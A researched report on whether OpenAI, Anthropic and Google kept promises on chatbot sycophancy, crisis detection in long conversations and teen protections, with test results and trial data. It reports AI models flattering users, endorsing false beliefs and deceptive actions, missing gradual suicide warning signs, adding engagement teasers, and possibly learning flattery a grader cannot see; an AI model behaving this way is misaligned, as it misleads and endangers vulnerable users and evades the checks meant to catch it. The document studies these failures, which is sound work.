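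OpenAI called the drop statistically significant and released the model anyway. It said online experiments had shown no increase in undesirable responses, and it would investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results. This doesn't clearly break its promise, because OpenAI never promised that every worse score would stop a launch. OpenAI also chose hard conversations for the test, and the May version of the previous model had scored only 85.2%. Still, good results from live users again outweighed a worse score on another test, which is what OpenAI had said it would guard against.

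Two other episodes are weaker evidence. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to a smaller model, o4-mini, within a week because automated monitoring had picked up more flagged content. The response was quick, but it came after release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes new alignment tests that can block a model even from internal use, but OpenAI introduced them for a model with dangerous hacking abilities and does not mention flattery as a reason to block it.

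Three months after promising to test for sycophancy, OpenAI published scores for its next major model, GPT-5, and for older models in the GPT-5 system card (August 2025). The contents page of the August 2026 card lists no such test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and the Astra card both describe simulated conversations about mental health and tests for deception, but give no sycophancy score alongside them.

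OpenAI may still run the test without publishing the results, and it promised only to run it. The mental health simulations also test for some of the same behavior. They ought to catch a model that confirms a delusion, the most dangerous kind of false agreement, but probably not one that praises a bad business plan or takes the user's side in every quarrel.

OpenAI said it "planned" an opt-in alpha testing phase "in some cases", but gave no date. Its release notes up to August 2026 list no such phase for a ChatGPT model, though that isn't enough to call the promise abandoned. Before GPT-5.5, the company collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners, but these were partners it selected, not ordinary users who volunteered. Outsiders can't see how much weight managers give to testers' impressions.

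**Offline tests have visibly improved.** The simulated users in OpenAI's newer mental health tests react to what the model writes, so a conversation can go wrong gradually, as real ones do. In another method in the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI takes recent user conversations with identifying details removed, has the new model write its own final reply, and estimates how often the model would break the rules. OpenAI admits these estimates can be significantly biased.

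Before 2025, OpenAI was often vague about changes to its models. In August 2024, it told users that it would like to explain how an update differed, but that measuring such differences was still a research problem. Its notices are now more specific. In January 2026, it announced a change to the system prompt that made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, a kind of change it might previously have made without telling users.

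But on 10 January 2026 OpenAI cut the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spends on its answers, and the notes list this only under 4 February, 25 days later. By then the company had found that it had also lowered another setting by mistake. The cut in thinking time has little to do with flattery, but it is the kind of subtle change OpenAI had promised to announce, and outsiders can't count any changes that it never announces.

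OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* included known limitations in June 2025, but the practice later lapsed. That month, the notice of a new voice model warned of odd variations in pitch and occasional sounds resembling adverts or gibberish, and the notice for o3-pro also listed limitations. Between October 2025 and May 2026, the notes describe six updates to the Instant models, which most people use for everyday chat, but explain no known limitations in how the models behave. The October 2026 notice of GPT-6's arrival explains none either.

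The August 2026 launch is the clearest breach. OpenAI had promised to explain limitations when announcing an update. It reported in the system card that GPT-5.6 Sol had done worse on simulated self-harm conversations, but its announcement to users, *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), links to the card without mentioning the result. Few ordinary users will look for limitations in a technical document.

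The company did better on some promises from its first post. It had said users would be able to choose among several default personalities. By November 2025 they could pick options such as Friendly, Candid and Quirky and adjust the chatbot's warmth, according to *OpenAI rolls out GPT-5.1, aiming for ‘smarter, warmer’ conversations*. The company had also said it would train its models away from sycophancy, and it did so for GPT-5.

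### How sycophantic are the models now?

Georgetown Law reviewed OpenAI's fixes in July 2025 and found only general descriptions of them, with no technical details or independent verification. OpenAI published its first numbers a week later, when it released GPT-5.

In the offline test, OpenAI gave each model a fixed set of messages that resembled real traffic and could draw out a sycophantic reply, then scored the replies, with lower scores being better. GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model 0.052 and its slower reasoning version 0.040. In the online test, OpenAI randomly sampled replies to real users during early A/B tests. Sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

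This is decent evidence of a real improvement, mainly because the results from two different methods agree. How much sycophancy remains is less clear, because OpenAI didn't explain what a score of 0.052 means in terms of actual replies and gave no starting rate for the online figures.

OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when it trained GPT-5. Mowshowitz (2025) argues in *GPT-5s Are Alive* that a model trained this way may learn to avoid flattery the grader recognises and keep the kinds it misses. He welcomes the short-term improvement, since GPT-4o's flattery was so blatant, but worries that training against visible flattery will eventually produce a subtler and more dangerous kind. The figures can't rule this out, because a flaw in the grader would affect both the training and the tests. To check for this, people who had no part in the training would have to grade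 the replies by a different method.

Anthropic's results varied with the test. In its December 2025 post on user wellbeing, it reported that its Claude 4.5 models scored 70% to 85% lower than the earlier Opus 4.1 for sycophancy and for encouraging delusions. In that test, one AI model played the user over many turns and another graded the conversation. In a harder test, Anthropic took real conversations in which an older Claude model may have been sycophantic and had the new models continue from the middle. Opus 4.5 corrected course only 10% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 37%.

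Both results can be true, because a model may rarely start flattering people but often continue once a conversation is full of flattery. The second test matters more for someone weeks into a delusion because it is closer to their situation. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing such a poor result, which fits its promise to be transparent about its methods and findings.

*ELEPHANT* (2025), by Myra Cheng of Stanford University and colleagues, examines a broader kind of agreement called social sycophancy, which it defines as excessive protection of the user's self-image. The researchers gave models the same moral conflicts from each person's point of view. In 48% of cases, the models told both people that they were in the right. The two answers can't both be sound, so the researchers didn't need to decide who was right.

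A second paper by Cheng and colleagues, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), measured how sycophancy affects users. Across 11 leading models, chatbots endorsed users' actions 50% more often than human advisers did, including when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. The researchers also ran two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Participants who got sycophantic replies became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated these replies as better and were more willing to use the chatbot again.

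Because the researchers assigned the replies at random, the experiments show that sycophancy caused these changes, at least in the short run. But the experiments dealt with ordinary quarrels, so they can't show that sycophancy causes psychosis. The models also date from 2025, so the results can't show whether Google kept its April 2026 promise that Gemini would not reinforce false beliefs. Checking that would require running the same test on Gemini before and after the change.

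These numbers shouldn't be ranked together because they measure different things. OpenAI's 0.052 is a score on an undefined scale, Anthropic's 70% to 85% is a change from its own older model, and Cheng's 50% is a comparison with human advisers. The tests also define sycophancy differently. If a chatbot tells someone that they were right to walk out on a friend, that may count as sycophancy in Cheng's test but wouldn't count in a test for factual errors. A model can also pass a one-question test and still fail a longer one such as Spiral-Bench, a public test that Sam Paech released in 2025, which runs 20-turn conversations with a simulated user who is easily led.

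Even one company's scores may not be comparable over time. OpenAI warns in its 2026 cards against comparing scores from different cards, because its policies, graders and test sets change. The safest comparisons are between models given the same test at the same time. OpenAI's August 2026 card has no such comparison for sycophancy, so readers can't reliably tell from it whether ChatGPT's current models are better or worse than GPT-5. In the launch post, OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol "offers a helpful correction when simply agreeing wouldn't be useful", but gives no figure to support this.

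### Is this just warmth, which users want?

Some users would say these efforts have gone too far. According to Surge AI, many complained that GPT-5 was stiff and robotic when it replaced GPT-4o. OpenAI later restored the older model for a time. But a cold chatbot can still agree with a false claim, and a warm one can avoid sycophancy in the way a good friend or doctor does, by being kind while telling someone they are wrong.

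OpenAI's Model Spec sensibly says that the assistant may acknowledge why a user holds a view, but shouldn't change the facts in its answer to suit that view. Testers can check for this without penalizing a warm tone by asking the same question twice, once with the user's opinion attached, and comparing the substance of the answers.

In practice, though, training a model to be warmer seems to make it somewhat more sycophantic. In a 2025 study, Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues at the University of Oxford trained five models to be warmer and more empathetic. The warmer versions had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher and were more likely to endorse a user's false belief, particularly when the user sounded sad. Anthropic also attributed its poor results to a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy. It had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more and found that this could feel excessive. Companies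 can probably reduce this trade-off with better training, but they shouldn't assume that a friendlier model is as honest as the one it replaces without testing it.

The argument from users' preferences is weaker, because what people like in a single reply is a poor guide to what they would choose if they could see the effect over months. Participants in Cheng's study preferred the replies that made them worse at handling their conflicts. OpenAI's A/B testers preferred HH, but within days its most vocal users were complaining about it.

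Commercial pressure can tempt a company to build a chatbot that keeps users coming back. In August 2025 OpenAI said its goal was not to hold people's attention. That October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His announcement linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. This doesn't show that OpenAI made its models more flattering to reach the target, and more people can use a product daily without anyone becoming dependent on it.

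But OpenAI made GPT-5.1 noticeably warmer that November, and in March 2026 it had to update GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce teasers such as "You'll never believe…" at the end of replies. The Model Behavior team had earlier complained that HH was also too eager to keep people talking.

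## Do crisis detection and crisis responses work as promised?

On 26 August 2025, the day Adam Raine's parents sued, OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT's safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". It has since released most of the crisis features it announced for adults. In tests, leading chatbots now usually suggest help when someone describes their troubles all at once, but most do much worse when the person reveals the same troubles gradually. OpenAI has published almost nothing to show whether its alerts reach anyone in time.

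### Why safeguards weaken in long conversations

OpenAI wrote that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows, which describes the problem more than it explains it. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT correctly points someone who mentions suicidal intent to a hotline, but many messages later it gives an answer that its safety training should have prevented.

Models probably give some poor crisis responses because they tend to stay consistent with the earlier conversation, including their own replies, according to Anthropic. If those replies were poor, a model is less likely to change course. Anthropic tested this by having several Claude models continue real conversations about suicide, self-harm and other struggles, which older Claude models had sometimes handled poorly. The older Opus 4.1 gave a suitable reply in only 36% of these conversations, while Sonnet 4.5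 did so in 73% and Opus 4.5 in 91%.

Developers may also train and test their models mostly on short exchanges. A conversation of several hundred messages would then be unlike most of what the safety training covered. This would fit OpenAI's remark that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, though OpenAI didn't say that its training was the cause.

Signs of a crisis can also be spread across a long conversation. Someone might mention poor sleep on Monday and skipped meals on Wednesday, and neither remark is alarming alone. A system that judges one message at a time will miss the pattern, and a new chat may start with no record of the old one. OpenAI admitted that its classifiers had sometimes underestimated how serious even individual messages were and let through content they should have blocked.

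### What OpenAI promised adults and what it delivered

On 2 September 2025, OpenAI published a plan for the next 120 days, ending on 31 December. It covered help for more kinds of crisis, easier access to emergency services and experts, trusted contacts, and protections for teenagers. OpenAI promised only to launch "as many of these improvements as possible" in that time, so a feature that arrived later didn't break the promise.

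The verdicts below apply as of November 2026.

| Promise | Timing OpenAI gave | What followed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break reminders in long sessions | "Starting today", 4 Aug 2025 | Launched that day | Kept |
| Send conversations showing acute distress to reasoning models | "Soon", 2 Sept 2025 | OpenAI reported doing so in Oct 2025 | Cannot be determined from outside |
| One-click access to emergency services | None | Helplines in the chat, but no sign of an emergency link by May 2026 | None, as there was no deadline |
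| Trusted Contact | "Soon", Feb 2026 | Rollout began 7 May 2026 | Kept |
| Reliable safeguards in long conversations | None | New safety updates described on 14 May 2026 | Cannot be determined from outside |

**Break reminders** came before the plan. During long sessions, OpenAI uses a pop-up to ask users whether it's a good time for a break. OpenAI showed it with two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". The company hasn't said how many people stop when they see it, so its effect is unknown.

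**Routing** software chooses between a quick chat model and a slower reasoning model. OpenAI said it would send some conversations to a reasoning model when it detected acute distress, whichever model the user had picked, because it had found that reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently. In October 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had re-routed sensitive conversations to safer models. But routing can't help someone whose distress the system fails to detect. To check the routing, an outsider would need a set of conversations labelled by clinicians and a record of which model answered each one.

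**Access to help** improved, though perhaps not in the way OpenAI had promised. By May 2026, ChatGPT could show a "Help is available" message with details of 988, the US crisis line, which is separate from the emergency services that send someone in person. In its list of safeguards that month, OpenAI wrote only that ChatGPT may encourage people to contact emergency services. OpenAI had also been exploring a network of licensed therapists that users could reach through ChatGPT, but the list doesn't include one.

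**Trusted Contact** began rolling out about four months after the 120-day plan ended, and ten weeks after OpenAI's promise of "soon".

**Safety summaries** address the problem that a new chat starts with no memory of the last one. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was researching this problem, and its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes the result. A model trained for safety reasoning writes short factual notes about earlier signs of danger, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI also retrained ChatGPT to notice warning signs that build up within one conversation.

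OpenAI reported that safe responses improved by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39% when the warning signs were spread over several conversations. For threats to other people, the gains were 16% and 52%, respectively. These gains are encouraging, but OpenAI gave no starting rates, so outsiders can't tell how safe ChatGPT has become.

The notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because a wrong note could make ChatGPT treat a healthy user as someone in danger. OpenAI keeps the notes for a "limited time" but doesn't say how long.

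These gains may not last from one model to the next, as GPT-5.6 Sol's worse results in simulated self-harm conversations suggested three months later.

### How a Trusted Contact alert works

An alert has to pass through several stages:

1. The user chooses one adult in the settings. That person must accept the invitation within a week for the feature to become active.
2. Automated systems look for talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern.
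3. If they find it, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch first and suggests ways to start the conversation.
4. A small team of specially trained people reviews the case. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
5. If the reviewers think the concern may be serious, the contact receives a brief email, text message or in-app notification. It explains that self-harm came up in a potentially concerning way and links to advice, but includes none of the conversation.

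Human review should prevent many false alarms, and the user gets a warning before anyone else. But one hour is only a target, and it could be too long for someone in immediate danger. OpenAI does not present the feature as a replacement for crisis services.

Many people may never hear of Trusted Contact, ChatGPT's feature to help those in crisis. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that when the reporter Rhitu Chatterjee looked for it in September, neither she, her editor nor several other users had ever seen ChatGPT mention it. A colleague then opened a new account, and the sign-up process didn't mention it either. When they asked ChatGPT's voice assistant about the feature, it suggested they might be thinking of another app.

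OpenAI told NPR that Trusted Contact didn't yet work in voice mode and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to someone who types about suicidal thoughts. The company claimed "good adoption" but gave no numbers. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, said OpenAI would ideally offer the feature to all users before any emergency. OpenAI could do this with a single screen at sign-up, so it's hard to see why it doesn't.

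### What happens after an alarm

OpenAI hasn't published how many alerts it sends, how quickly it sends them, or what the contacts do in response. Better evidence comes from Sona, a small mental health chatbot whose clinicians phone users who may be suicidal. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) reports a trial that Sona's developer ran.

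In July 2026, 650 adults with at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety began using Sona. Clinicians received an alert if a user reported suicidal thoughts in a standard questionnaire, or if a classifier found signs of them in a finished conversation. Over 30 days, 172 people triggered at least one alert.

In a separate set of conversations labelled by four clinical experts, the classifier flagged all 58 in which someone was actively suicidal and only 2 of the 309 in which nobody was in danger. Clinicians first tried to contact people after an average of 11.5 minutes, but they reached only 73 of the 172.

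Clinicians completed 71 risk assessments and found only one person at acute risk. That person hadn't responded to calls, emails or texts after their first alert. A month later they replied to a text and described a concrete plan. The clinician called the county crisis service, which arranged for local police to visit. The person told the officers that they didn't intend to kill themselves, and nobody took them to hospital.

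This was a small trial with recruited participants, and most alerts came from the questionnaire, which ChatGPT doesn't use. Still, the trial suggests that a company could reliably detect people in crisis but fail to reach most of them. Trusted Contact might do better because people are more likely to answer a friend than an unknown clinician, but the friend may be asleep and has no clinical training.

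### Why most alarms are false

ChatGPT's size makes all this harder. OpenAI has estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, of whom 150,000 (0.15%) are at risk. Suppose also that its detector catches 90% of those at risk (its sensitivity) and clears 99% of everyone else (its specificity).

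- The detector catches 135,000 people at risk and misses 15,000.
- It also flags 1% of the other 99.85 million users, which is 998,500 people.
- That makes about 1.13 million alarms, of which only about 12% are right.

If a person spent five minutes on each alarm, checking them all would take around 94,000 hours, a week's work for about 2,400 full-time reviewers. ChatGPT has roughly nine times as many users as this example. A "small team" can keep up only if the company reviews far fewer cases, which it can do by limiting the service to people who have signed up or by setting a stricter threshold.

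A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more people. If it raised specificity to 99.9% but lowered sensitivity to 70%, the detector would raise about 205,000 alarms, half of them correct, and miss 45,000 people instead of 15,000. Even if a detector were as accurate as Sona's was on its benchmark, only about one in five of its alarms would be correct in this population.

The best threshold for detecting a crisis depends on what the system does next. A user can ignore a helpline banner shown by mistake. A mistaken message to a friend is worse, and a mistaken police visit can be frightening and dangerous. It therefore makes sense to require stronger evidence for sending an alert than for showing a banner. OpenAI's system seems to work this way, but without its thresholds or error rates, outsiders can't judge whether the thresholds are well chosen.

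### Anthropic's banner and Google's panel

Anthropic relies mainly on its helpline banner. The classifier that triggers it looks for possible suicidal thoughts and for fiction centred on suicide or self-harm. According to Anthropic's safety protocol, the system is also meant to respond when someone asks how to help another person in distress. Such broad criteria are reasonable when the only consequence is a banner.

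The helplines come from ThroughLine, a company that maintains a network of vetted services in more than 170 countries. According to Anthropic's help page, users may also see a link to a digital safety plan, a short personal plan for getting through suicidal thoughts.

In December 2025, Anthropic published test results for how its models respond to users at risk. When a single message showed clear risk, its three newest models responded appropriately about 99% of the time. In conversations of several turns, the figure was 86% for Opus 4.5 and 78% for Sonnet 4.5, compared with 56% for the older Opus 4.1. The two tests used different scenarios, so the drop doesn't precisely measure the effect of conversation length. Anthropic gave no figures for its crisis-detection classifier, such as how many people in danger it misses.

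Independent testing provides some support for the banner. Testers from Common Sense Media (2026), using accounts that represented teenagers, found that Claude offered crisis resources when they signalled a crisis and held firm when they pushed back.

Google has published less about performance. Jones Bell and Richardson wrote in April 2026 that Gemini's one-touch panel would let users call, text or chat with a hotline, or visit its website. Google also pledged $30 million over three years to help crisis hotlines expand, which matters because a referral does little good if nobody answers. But the announcement includes no data on how often Gemini detects a crisis or how many users contact a hotline through the panel.

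### Independent tests of single messages

The study that first drew wide attention to chatbots' answers about suicide came out the same day as the Raine lawsuit. Researchers from RAND and Harvard asked three chatbots 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. Clinicians had rated how risky it would be to answer each question directly. According to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered 'High Risk' Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds*, no chatbot directly answered the questions in the highest-risk group, but ChatGPT directly answered 78% of those in the second-highest.

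The researchers ran that test in October 2024 on GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, before the companies made any of the promises in this section.

In a larger and more useful follow-up, *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) put the same 30 questions to five chatbots in March 2026. They tested each chatbot through both its public app and its application programming interface (API), which gives software developers more direct access to the model, and collected 30,000 replies in total.

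The apps were usually more cautious than the APIs. They directly answered 4.6% of the questions in the highest risk group, compared with 24.8% through the APIs, and 48.4% in the next group, compared with 80.1%. Much of this caution therefore seems to come from protections that companies add to their own apps, and other apps built on the same models may lack them. Gemini was the exception, and answered slightly more questions directly in its app. The researchers tested it a month before Google announced its new safeguards, so the results aren't evidence that those safeguards failed.

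In its app, ChatGPT directly answered about 41% of the high-risk questions. This figure isn't comparable with the 78% from 2024, because the earlier test used the API. Through the API, the newer GPT-5.3 directly answered 61%, still lower than in 2024, but the model tested then was also smaller.

Refusing to answer isn't always safer than answering directly, because some of the questions ask for help. When the researchers wrote that they were having suicidal thoughts and asked for advice, Grok's app never gave a direct answer in 100 attempts, while ChatGPT's gave one 95 times. More worryingly, 26% of the apps' direct answers to questions in the two riskiest groups included no referral to a crisis service or professional.

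The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested whether GPT-5 was safer than GPT-4o. It sent each model 120 prompts about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and substance abuse, according to Quinn in *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats*. GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 53% of them and GPT-4o to 43%, as Landymore reports in *Study Finds GPT-5 Is Actually Worse Than GPT-4o, New Research Finds*.

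This may not contradict OpenAI's August 2025 claim that GPT-5 reduced poor responses in mental health emergencies by more than 25% compared with GPT-4o, because a model could get better at responding to someone in crisis while getting worse at handling requests for harmful information. With only 120 prompts per model, a gap of ten points could also be chance.

The Center blamed "safe completion", OpenAI's newer training method, in which the model gives as much help as it safely can instead of simply refusing. It argued that this method prevents harmful answers less effectively than refusal did, according to MLex's *OpenAI's latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO's research says* (2025). That argument is fair for requests for dangerous details but weaker for people in distress, who may need the chatbot to keep talking. The Center also criticised GPT-5 for inviting users to continue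 the conversation. Such an invitation is harmful if it offers more dangerous information, but may help if it asks whether the person is safe.

### Independent tests of longer conversations

None of those tests covers the weakness that OpenAI admitted in August 2025. The best test of it so far comes from the University of Oxford. For *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) worked with three community mental health support workers to write a 21-turn conversation about everyday tasks, such as cooking and replying to a friend. The user also drops five hints of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. One of the milder hints is "sorry slow, not sleeping well".

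The user gave all five hints in the last message in one version and one hint every five turns in the other. Two of the support workers decided what kind of reply each scenario called for, from gently suggesting support to setting the task aside to deal with the danger. The researchers then ran more than 7,400 conversations with six models and graded the final reply in each.

| Model | Met the standard, hints together | Met the standard, hints spread out |
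|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

When the hints were spread out, the support workers barely changed their expectations, but four of the six models responded far more weakly. The surrounding conversation was the same in both versions, which is strong evidence that the timing of the hints matters. The result also held when the researchers repeated the hints word for word.

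The 3% for GPT-5.5 sounds worse than it is. The support workers' standard was demanding, and GPT-5.5 at least suggested support in 71% of the conversations with spread-out hints. The researchers also graded only the final reply, so a model got no credit for suggesting help earlier if it didn't repeat the suggestion. A Claude model did the grading, which could have favoured Anthropic's models. But one of the researchers graded 80 replies herself, and her grades closely matched the model's. Such a bias also wouldn't easily explain why GPT-5.5's score dropped so far when only the timing changed.

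The more important limit is that Peart and colleagues tested the models through an API, with no system prompt and with reasoning switched off. ChatGPT users have extra protections, including routing and safety summaries. Cantor and colleagues found that the apps are usually more cautious than the models alone, so ChatGPT itself would probably do better than 3%. How much better is unknown, so it's too early to say that OpenAI has broken its promise of reliable safeguards in long conversations, though the evidence leans that way. OpenAI could easily run the same test on ChatGPT and publish the result.

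Peart and colleagues suggest that Claude may have done so much better partly because of the companies' written rules. Anthropic asks Claude to protect users' interests and to share information they would want even if they haven't asked for it. OpenAI's Model Spec puts more weight on what the user requested, so a model following it might help with dinner and ignore the remark about sleep. The researchers' data can't show whether the rules caused the difference, but a company could test this by giving one model two different sets of instructions.

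An earlier experiment by Liu and colleagues, which the Oxford researchers review, supports the same conclusion. Three chatbots received the same statements about suicide risk either in one prompt or over five turns. They intervened appropriately in 87.5% of single-prompt cases and 50% of five-turn cases. The single prompt also included an instruction to consider all the earlier statements, which may explain some of the gap.

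Clinicians built other multi-turn tests in 2026, and a shared one would make it easier to compare companies. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, checked whether VERA-MH, an open-source test that uses simulated conversations, gives the same safety ratings as expert clinicians. Most of the team works for Spring Health, a mental health care provider. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) describes a 20-turn test that separately scores whether a companion chatbot recognises the danger and what it does next. This is useful because a chatbot can notice distress and still respond badly.

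A test's results can depend on its grading method. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), an AI judge scores each reply with only the message just before it as context. This helps show where a conversation goes wrong, but it can miss danger that becomes clear only across several messages. The researchers also scored whole conversations, which partly makes up for this.

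Experts don't always agree on what counts as a good reply. In a study that Peart and colleagues cite, three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies and often disagreed, because some put safety first and others cared more about keeping the person engaged or about cultural context. A modest difference between two models' scores may therefore reflect the test writers' judgment as much as the models' behavior, but a fall from 59% to 3% is too large to explain that way.

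### Privacy and intervening too much

All these systems have to scan private conversations, and people may stop confiding in a chatbot if they think it could report them. Trusted Contact addresses this concern fairly well because it is voluntary, the user gets a warning first, and the contact never sees the conversation, although OpenAI's reviewers may. Safety summaries are harder to defend because OpenAI describes no way for users to opt in or out. OpenAI's best argument is that it makes the summaries only in rare, high-risk situations and doesn't use them to personalise ChatGPT.

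Some people also worry that chatbots will overreact, for example by giving a hotline number to someone who is merely sad or is writing a crime novel. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without safety summaries, and Anthropic reported that its models refused fewer than one in a thousand harmless requests on these topics. The support workers in the Oxford study wanted at least a gentle suggestion of help in every scenario, including the mildest.

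Alerting another person is more intrusive. In the Sona trial, interviewed users said they appreciated the clinician's call, even when they felt they didn't need it. But the call surprised them, even though the app had told them it might happen. One user was uncomfortable giving emergency contacts to a stranger. The researchers interviewed only a handful of people, all of whom had answered the call, so the interviews may have missed users who resented being called.

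People at risk may be divided on whether to name a contact. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention nonprofit, told NPR that people in her focus groups wanted a way to choose a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, pointed out that people who are seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden to others, so they may be reluctant to name anyone. Both points favour asking people to name a contact while they are well.

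Calling the police is the most drastic response. In August 2025 OpenAI said that trained staff review conversations in which users seem to be planning to harm others, and may refer serious and imminent threats to law enforcement. It didn't refer cases of self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy. That choice is defensible given so many false alarms, but it leaves a suicidal adult who has no Trusted Contact with only the chatbot's replies and a helpline. The Tumbler Ridge families allege that OpenAI failed to report a user even where its policy allowed it to. Under Anthropic's protocol, staff weigh how specific and imminent a suicide risk is when someone reports a concern, but the protocol doesn't specify when, if ever, they would call the police.

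## Do the protections for teenagers do what parents were told?

Adults who use ChatGPT can decide whether anyone else hears about a crisis, but for teenagers, OpenAI promised parents alerts, stricter rules on what the chatbot may say, and software to spot children who had signed up as adults. Some of these protections work. In tests during 2026, ChatGPT consistently refused explicit sexual roleplay and usually urged troubled teenagers to talk to an adult. But parents rarely received alerts, and outsiders can't tell how many children the software misses.

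### What OpenAI told parents

OpenAI launched parental controls on 29 September 2025, meeting its own one-month deadline. A parent and a teenager link their accounts by invitation. The parent can then set quiet hours when ChatGPT won't open, switch off features such as memory and voice, and keep the teenager's chats out of model training. Parents can't read the chats. A teenager can unlink at any time, but OpenAI tells the parent.

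According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), trained staff review the cases that software flags, as with Trusted Contact, and OpenAI contacts the parent if the reviewers see signs of acute distress. The company expected some false alarms but thought it "better to act and alert a parent so they can step in". By late November 2026, according to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, the alerts also covered signs of disordered eating and accounts that OpenAI had permanently closed over violence.

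These controls do nothing for families that never link their accounts. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, argues in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that parental controls fail most families because people don't understand or adopt them.

Age prediction is meant to protect those teenagers too. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (January 2026) lists the signals its model combines: how long the account has existed, when the user is active, how they use ChatGPT over time, and the age they gave. OpenAI's help page adds the general topics they discuss. If the model estimates that someone is under 18, ChatGPT applies teen protections automatically. An adult wrongly placed under these protections can prove their age to Persona, an identity-checking company, with a selfie or an official ID. OpenAI said it defaults to the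 safer experience when it isn't confident about someone's age.

The system makes mistakes in both directions. At one stage of testing it classed about 12% of minors as adults, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in NDTV's *'Adult Mode' On ChatGPT Delayed Amid Concerns Over Suicide Cases*. The report also gave an internal estimate of 100 million weekly users under 18. The number of minors left without protections is probably lower than the 12 million these figures imply, because teenagers who give their real age get the protections anyway. The current error rate may also be quite different.

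Parental controls and alerts also stop if ChatGPT wrongly decides that a linked teenager has turned 18. Parents are notified, but according to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*, only the teenager can correct the error, by verifying their age. A teenager who dislikes the controls has little reason to do so.

OpenAI also wrote rules for under-18s into its Model Spec. Under these rules, ChatGPT should not present itself as a teenager's friend on its own initiative, suggest that it has feelings for them, or claim to be conscious. It also should not take part in first-person sexual or violent roleplay with them, even if the scene isn't graphic.

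On 18 August 2026 OpenAI brought these protections together as ChatGPT for Teens. It is a set of instructions, classifiers and settings within ChatGPT, not a separate app or model, and it applies to users OpenAI knows or believes to be 13 to 17. At launch, OpenAI also added homework features, promised alerts about eating disorders, and referred to an updated version of its under-18 rules.

The verdicts below apply as of late November 2026.

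| What OpenAI told parents | Date | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Parental controls within a month | 2 Sept 2025 | Kept |
| Alerts when a linked teen shows acute distress | 29 Sept 2025 | Kept in form but failing in tests |
| Safer settings when a user's age is in doubt | 20 Jan 2026 | Cannot be determined from outside |
| More frequent break reminders for heavy users | 16 July 2026 | Kept in form but failing in tests |
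| No explicit sexual roleplay with teens | 18 Aug 2026 | Kept |
| No implied feelings or encouragement of dependence | 18 Aug 2026 | Kept in form but failing in tests |

### Crisis replies before and after the launch

The fullest test of these promises is the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), published on 7 October. The Institute tested ChatGPT's teen accounts between 13 July and 17 August, then ran the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts between 25 August and 28 September. It sent more than 4,000 prompts across the two rounds.

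The set included 390 prompts about mental health. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of them called for a crisis resource, meaning a hotline, a specific kind of professional or a general medical service. The table shows how often ChatGPT's replies to those 201 prompts contained each kind of help.

| Reply | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
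| Referred to a specific professional | 68% | 58% |
| Pointed to a general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Gave at least one of these | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged talking to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent wording, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

After the launch, ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the referrals that the psychiatrists thought necessary, and it had missed almost as many before. The drop of three percentage points on 201 prompts is about six replies, which could easily be chance.

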